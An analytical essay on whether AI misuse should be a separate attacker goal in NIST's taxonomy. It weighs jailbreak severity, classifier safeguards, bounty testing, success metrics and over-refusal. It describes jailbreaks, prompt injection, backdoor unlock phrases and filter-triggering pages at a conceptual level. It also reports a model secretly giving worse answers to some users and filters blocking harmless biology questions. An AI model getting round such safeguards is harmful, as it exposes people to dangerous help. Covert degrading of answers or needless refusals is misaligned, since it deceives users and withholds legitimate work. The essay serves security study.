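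The department had no agreed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The CERT Coordination Center had given a low severity rating to two jailbreaks that worked across most of the industry, yet fourteen months later a narrower one contributed to the worldwide withdrawal of two products. Models had become much better at hacking in the meantime, which explains some of the difference. But Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so a company can't plan around a rule under which any jailbreak might lead to a recall.

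In the settlement that followed, Anthropic agreed to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and tell the government about them. It will also take part in a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities that an executive order established on 2 June, so jailbreaks of its models may reach officials alongside ordinary software flaws. The May 2026 rules of its main bounty program, however, excluded jailbreaks.

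## Whether misuse has attacks, defences and measures of its own

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask people to report jailbreaks separately from ordinary security flaws, but a separate inbox doesn't make misuse a separate attacker goal. A new category should arguably pass four tests:

- It sorts cases that the existing categories leave out or confuse.
- It picks out distinct attacks.
- It calls for distinct defences, or distinct ways of measuring how well they work.
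- Other people adopt it.

Privacy, which researchers added to the list in 2011, does well on all four criteria. A medical record can leak without a wrong output or an interruption. Attackers have techniques for inferring whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and differential privacy offers both a measure and a defence. Later taxonomies kept the category.

### Cases the older goals leave out or confuse

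Making misuse a separate goal fills a smaller gap. If integrity means correct behaviour, it already covers all four test cases, though a category for misuse enablement would mostly separate attacks by the user from attacks on the user, which integrity doesn't. If integrity means only accurate predictions, the weapons case doesn't clearly fit any of the three existing goals.

Newer safeguards have created a case that may be judged differently in terms of misuse than in terms of integrity. Anthropic deliberately set the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin and admits that it includes many uses Anthropic "would prefer to allow".

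Suppose a programmer rewords one of these harmless requests until it gets through. Under the 2025 edition's definition, this is misuse enablement, because the programmer deliberately bypassed a technical restriction. It is also an integrity violation if the model's answer falls outside S, the set of permitted outputs. The answer is outside S if S contains only what the filter should let through, but inside S if S contains everything Anthropic is happy for people to have.

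Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 to be minor. Such cases clearly count as misuse enablement, but that category groups the programmer with the person who wants a weapon.

People who agree on the category can still disagree about whether an attack worked. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

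Privacy depends partly on what an owner chooses to restrict, as misuse does, so this dependence alone doesn't rule out misuse as a separate goal. The 2025 edition treats the extraction of a system prompt as a privacy compromise, but Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to stop people from extracting them. The same attack therefore reveals a secret only if the company keeps its prompt private.

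### One entry in NIST's index

The 2025 edition introduced a numbered index of attacks. Vassilev, the edition's lead author, explains in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (2025) that the index lets people refer to attacks precisely and helps companies build products that check compliance. The index is a natural place to look for any attacks specific to misuse.

These are the entries that the 2025 edition gives for generative systems.

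| Attacker goal | Entries in the index | Entries under no other goal |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 3 | 0 |
| Integrity | 6 | 2 |
| Privacy | 9 | 6 |
| Misuse | 1 | 0 |

The only entry for misuse is prompt injection, which also appears under the other three goals with the same number. A company that cites only that number hasn't specified whether an attacker stole a system prompt or obtained weapons instructions.

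Misuse's lack of an attack of its own in this half of the index may not count much against it, because availability has none there either, and few people would drop availability from the list for that reason. Availability does have its own attacks in the half on predictive systems, which includes attacks that make a model use far more time and energy than normal.

The index also seems incomplete. It omits fine-tuning circumvention, an attack on restrictions that appears in the edition's glossary and in its main diagram of generative attacks. It lists backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy but not under misuse, although this attack can plant a phrase that unlocks forbidden answers.

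These omissions are probably oversights. The index also leaves out an attack on availability, in which a hidden instruction gives the model a time-consuming background task, even though that attack has a number in the text. The error that NIST reported in June 2025 is on the previous page of the index, so it doesn't explain the short list under misuse.

If the two missing attacks were added, misuse would have three entries, and fine-tuning circumvention would appear under no other goal. That may be only because its definition mentions refusals, but some privacy attacks are likewise unique to privacy only because their definitions mention the private information that the attacker wants.

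The index also numbers "supply chain attacks" in the same series as the four goals, although a supply chain is a route for an attack, not a goal. Someone who offers a sabotaged model for download may want it to give wrong answers, or may want a hidden way around its refusals. A heading in the index is therefore weak evidence that NIST has identified a goal.

Those who count misuse as a fourth goal can reply that sorting attacks by goal is different from sorting them by technique. The 2025 edition lists some attacks several times for this reason, and Barreno and colleagues had already separated the two for attacks on spam filters.

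That reply seems right, so misuse sharing prompt injection with the other goals is only weak evidence that it isn't a separate goal. Likewise, even if a fuller index listed a technique that only misusers need, that wouldn't by itself show that they have a separate goal. Defences are probably better evidence, because the main practical reason to classify attacks is to decide what to do about them.

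### Filters for particular hazards

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to defend against one kind of misuse. They followed a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. The rules focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers made the classifiers by further training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then used them to guard the same model.

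Fable 5's hacking safeguards, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes, extend this approach. They work in two stages:

1. A probe examines the model's internal activity as it handles each conversation. It screens all traffic.
2. If the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The classifier's verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block.

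On most of Anthropic's products, a weaker model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, then answers in Fable 5's place. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden hacking requests, versions altered to resemble jailbreaks, and attacks that its automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it thinks these tasks make widespread abuse possible.

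Anthropic also tested the safeguards on a benchmark in which models try to exploit flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 turns. But the benchmark is meant to test hacking ability, and its requests are not disguised. The result shows that the safeguards recognise hacking, which is only part of stopping a jailbreaker.

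Filters like these have no close equivalent among defences against the hidden-instruction case. A response recommending a fraudulent website may not mention any dangerous topic, so a filter that looks for weapons or hacking would probably let it through.

But each filter defends against a particular hazard, so a weapons filter doesn't block insults. Unlike NIST's definition of misuse enablement, the filters depend on the content, because someone has to specify which chemistry questions are forbidden before anyone can train a classifier to detect them. So misuse may be a single category of attack that needs several quite different defences.

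A company can evidently use the same kind of filter against attackers with different goals. Fable 5's filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The Decoder reports that they also cover distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to copy its abilities into another model. Distillation resembles model extraction, which the 2025 edition puts under privacy.

### Bans, identity checks and trusted access

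Some defences depend on who the user is. The 2025 edition suggests that companies monitor for attacks by their own users, ban those who appear to have malicious intentions, and check the identity of individuals or organisations. Against hidden instructions, it recommends mainly technical measures, such as training models to trust some sources over others, removing instructions from outside material, and splitting work between models with different permissions.

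| Defence | Weapons and abusive-text cases | Hidden-instruction case |
|---|---|---|
| Banning the account | Removes the attacker, at least until they open another | Removes the victim |
| Checking the user's identity | Can separate a toxicologist from a stranger | Doesn't identify the author of the web page |
| Ignoring instructions in outside material | Little help, because the user types the request | Stops the attack if it works |
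| Warning the user | Useless, because the user wants the output | Can help the user avoid the fraud |

Identity matters for misuse partly because the same act can be legitimate or criminal. A company may hire someone to break into its network and report the weaknesses, and that person does much the same things as a criminal hacker. Anthropic blocks this work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to restrict access to people it knows are acting properly. It suggests that security professionals use Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program instead. Access to Mythos 5 also depends on vetting.

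Anthropic has done something similar for biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists a Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers professionals certain Claude models with more permissive safeguards. A verified biologist and an anonymous user may therefore get different answers to the same question. Verifying users would not defend against hidden instructions, since a biologist's assistant is no less likely to read a malicious web page.

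However, account controls also help against some attacks on privacy. The 2025 edition mentions limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones as defences against people who try to copy a model, and a company could equally ban a customer who extracts other people's phone numbers. These controls seem to be available because the attacker is a user, whatever that user wants. They are good evidence for separating the weapons case from the hidden-instruction case but weaker evidence for separating misuse from privacy.

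A few defences take effect after a restriction has failed, and these seem more specific to misuse. One is watermarking, which puts a detectable pattern into a model's output so that others can recognise it as machine-made. This might help a website trace abusive posts to a model. The 2025 edition warns that no watermarking technique works in all circumstances and that attackers have often removed watermarks. It also suggests that defenders use AI to find flaws in their own systems before misusers do, which protects the potential victims of a jailbreak but doesn't make the jailbreak harder.

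Vendors have built many detectors to catch both jailbreaks and hidden instructions, so the two sets of defences overlap. But developers still test for the two attacks separately. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 covers malicious use of agents and prompt injection against them in separate sections of the same chapter.

### Effort to break and harm enabled

The attack success rate works for nearly any attacker goal, because one can count successful thefts of a system prompt as well as successful jailbreaks. It also has the weaknesses that Chouldechova and colleagues describe. People who test safeguards against misuse have added at least two other kinds of measure: the effort an attack takes and the harm it makes possible.

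For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic offered a bounty for universal jailbreaks and gave testers ten questions about weapons, chosen so that the answers weren't hazardous. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417), based partly on a survey of active testers. The researchers concluded that the classifiers had defended the model against universal jailbreaks.

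ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that its bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, and that outside testing organisations also found none. Hours without success show only that a safeguard is probably not easy to break. The testers also faced different models and hazards, so the difference in hours doesn't mean the older classifiers were nearly five times as strong.

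We can estimate roughly how much 1,000 hours without success tells us. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is

e^(−λT).

With T = 1,000, this chance stays above 5 per cent as long as λ is below about 0.003, or about one jailbreak every 330 hours. The result is therefore compatible with a universal jailbreak that takes one skilled person about eight weeks of full-time work, which a government could easily fund even if a hobbyist might give up.

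When every system eventually breaks, the effort needed to break it is a better measure than the success rate, because effort can still differ greatly between models, as the UK AI Security Institute found in 2025. But this measure isn't unique to misuse. Kaneko and Baldwin counted the queries needed to steal system prompts as well as those needed for jailbreaks.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) measures success in a way that comes closer to harm. The researchers first collected answers to eight forbidden questions from a model without safeguards, and used them to set the level of detail expected. A language model then graded each jailbroken answer for the information it contained. If the unguarded model scores U and the jailbroken one scores J, the attack succeeds on that question when

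J / U ≥ 0.5.

The testers had to find a strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. A jailbroken answer counts as a success if it scores at least half as much as the unguarded model's answer. If the unguarded model scores 20, for example, the jailbroken answer needs at least 10. This rule prevents vague or nonsensical answers from counting as successes, as they did for some earlier graders. But if the unguarded model scores only 2, a jailbroken answer needs just 1, and both answers may be harmless.

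When measuring effort, the researchers counted only queries from people whom the classifiers refused more than 5 per cent of the time, because others might have been using the programme for something besides attacking the model.

Another way to measure what a safeguard protects is to compare the model it guards with the model an attacker gets instead. When Fable 5's safeguards work, an attacker gets help from Opus 4.8 and loses the difference in ability between the two, which is large. With its safeguards off, the model behind Fable 5 produced a fully working exploit in 88.4 per cent of 250 trials with flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8 per cent for Opus 4.8.

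The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of the same model in 2026, and the model versions completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. The institute judged the model capable of attacking small, weakly protected networks once it was inside them. These tests measure what the model could do for an attacker if its safeguards failed completely, but not how hard the safeguards are to break, so a developer needs to measure both.

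Anthropic's draft severity scale compares what a jailbreak lets attackers do with what they can already do using other tools. This comparison is probably the most distinctive measure of misuse. A chatbot's developer has good reason to ask what a weapons maker could have learned without the chatbot, whereas a hospital that loses a patient's records doesn't usually reduce its estimate of the harm by counting the records that the thief could have stolen elsewhere.

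### When a safeguard blocks honest users

Filters against misuse also stop people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every million requests are dangerous and that a filter blocks 99 per cent of them and 1 per cent of harmless requests. It would stop 99 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 101 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Lowering the threshold for blocking would stop more attackers but also more honest users.

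The Decoder reports that Fable 5's filters left more than 95 per cent of sessions unaffected. But the affected sessions were concentrated among people in a few fields. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was redirected to the weaker model.

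*Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects independent testers' results, which show how uneven the loss in performance was. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 once with the weaker model answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure.

| Test | Weaker model answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI's overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
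| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Fable 5's overall score barely changed, but it fell from second place to 94th on the science questions. In another test, of long tasks for AI agents, it refused about 35 per cent. The safeguards would have made the model almost unusable for a biologist's work, though a programmer might hardly have noticed them.

For a spam filter, blocking legitimate mail is a loss of availability, and blocking a legitimate biology question is much the same. It isn't an availability attack, because the owner caused it and no adversary was involved. The fallback model also reduces the loss, since the biologist gets a weaker answer instead of none. (Developers who connect to the model through their own software get an outright refusal unless they turn the fallback on.)

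This comparison gives some support for keeping the older list of three goals. If over-refusal counts as an availability problem, as blocking legitimate mail does for a spam filter, then jailbreaking the filter seems to belong under integrity. Those who want to add misuse as a fourth goal would have to argue that a chatbot's filter is different because it protects other people rather than a mailbox.

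An attacker could also exploit over-refusal. If certain subjects trigger a filter, someone might put text about them in a web page so that an AI assistant refuses to deal with the page. This would be an availability attack, like the one on the SpamBayes filter, and the safeguard against misuse would have made it possible.

Under another safeguard, Fable 5 briefly and secretly gave worse answers to users who seemed to be building advanced language models. After complaints, Anthropic switched to openly sending these requests to Opus 4.8. Most people would call it an attack on integrity if an outsider secretly degraded a chatbot's answers.

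Anthropic has since reduced the disruption to honest users. In August 2026, it retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its own tests. Questions about symptoms or school biology should now usually get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so the new version remains unsuitable for professional research.

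Anthropic kept a wide safety margin on hacking for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable. The company reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more blocking than on Opus 5, and no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Reporting only the jailbreak result would make the safeguard look better than it is, because a filter that blocked everything would also have no jailbreaks.

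### Who has adopted the fourth goal

Vassilev's slides list misuse as an attacker goal beside availability, integrity and privacy. In May 2026 the OECD published a summary of the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy that leaves misuse out of the goals. It describes the taxonomy as classifying attackers' goals by "availability, integrity, or privacy", and mentions "misuse violations" only later, in a list of generative AI attacks that also includes prompt injection and supply chain attacks.

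The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups attacks by the direction they move between data and models. It puts jailbreaks with poisoning and harmful fine-tuning, because in all three the attacker uses data to change what a model does. It has no category for misuse but, unlike NIST's index, it keeps jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning together.

Wang and Luan also have a category called "protection-bypass attacks", which covers breaking encryption and removing watermarks, where the attacker transforms protected data. Circumvention is therefore an organising idea in their survey too, but they apply it to protected data and not to the restrictions on a model's use that jailbreaks bypass.

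Other schemes classify jailbreaks differently. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security calls them evasion attacks, and MITRE files them under Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its 2025 list of risks for language model applications. That list ranks weaknesses rather than sorting attackers' goals, so it neither supports nor contradicts NIST's choice of misuse as a fourth goal. NIST is working with OWASP on the security of AI agents, which may bring their terms closer together.

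Organisations seem to separate misuse from other attacks more in practice than in their taxonomies. The American testing centre CAISI measured jailbreaks and agent hijacking separately when it evaluated DeepSeek's models, and the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks alone. Neither requires accepting misuse as a goal on a par with integrity, availability and privacy, since a company may also keep separate statistics on phishing and stolen passwords without adding either to the triad.
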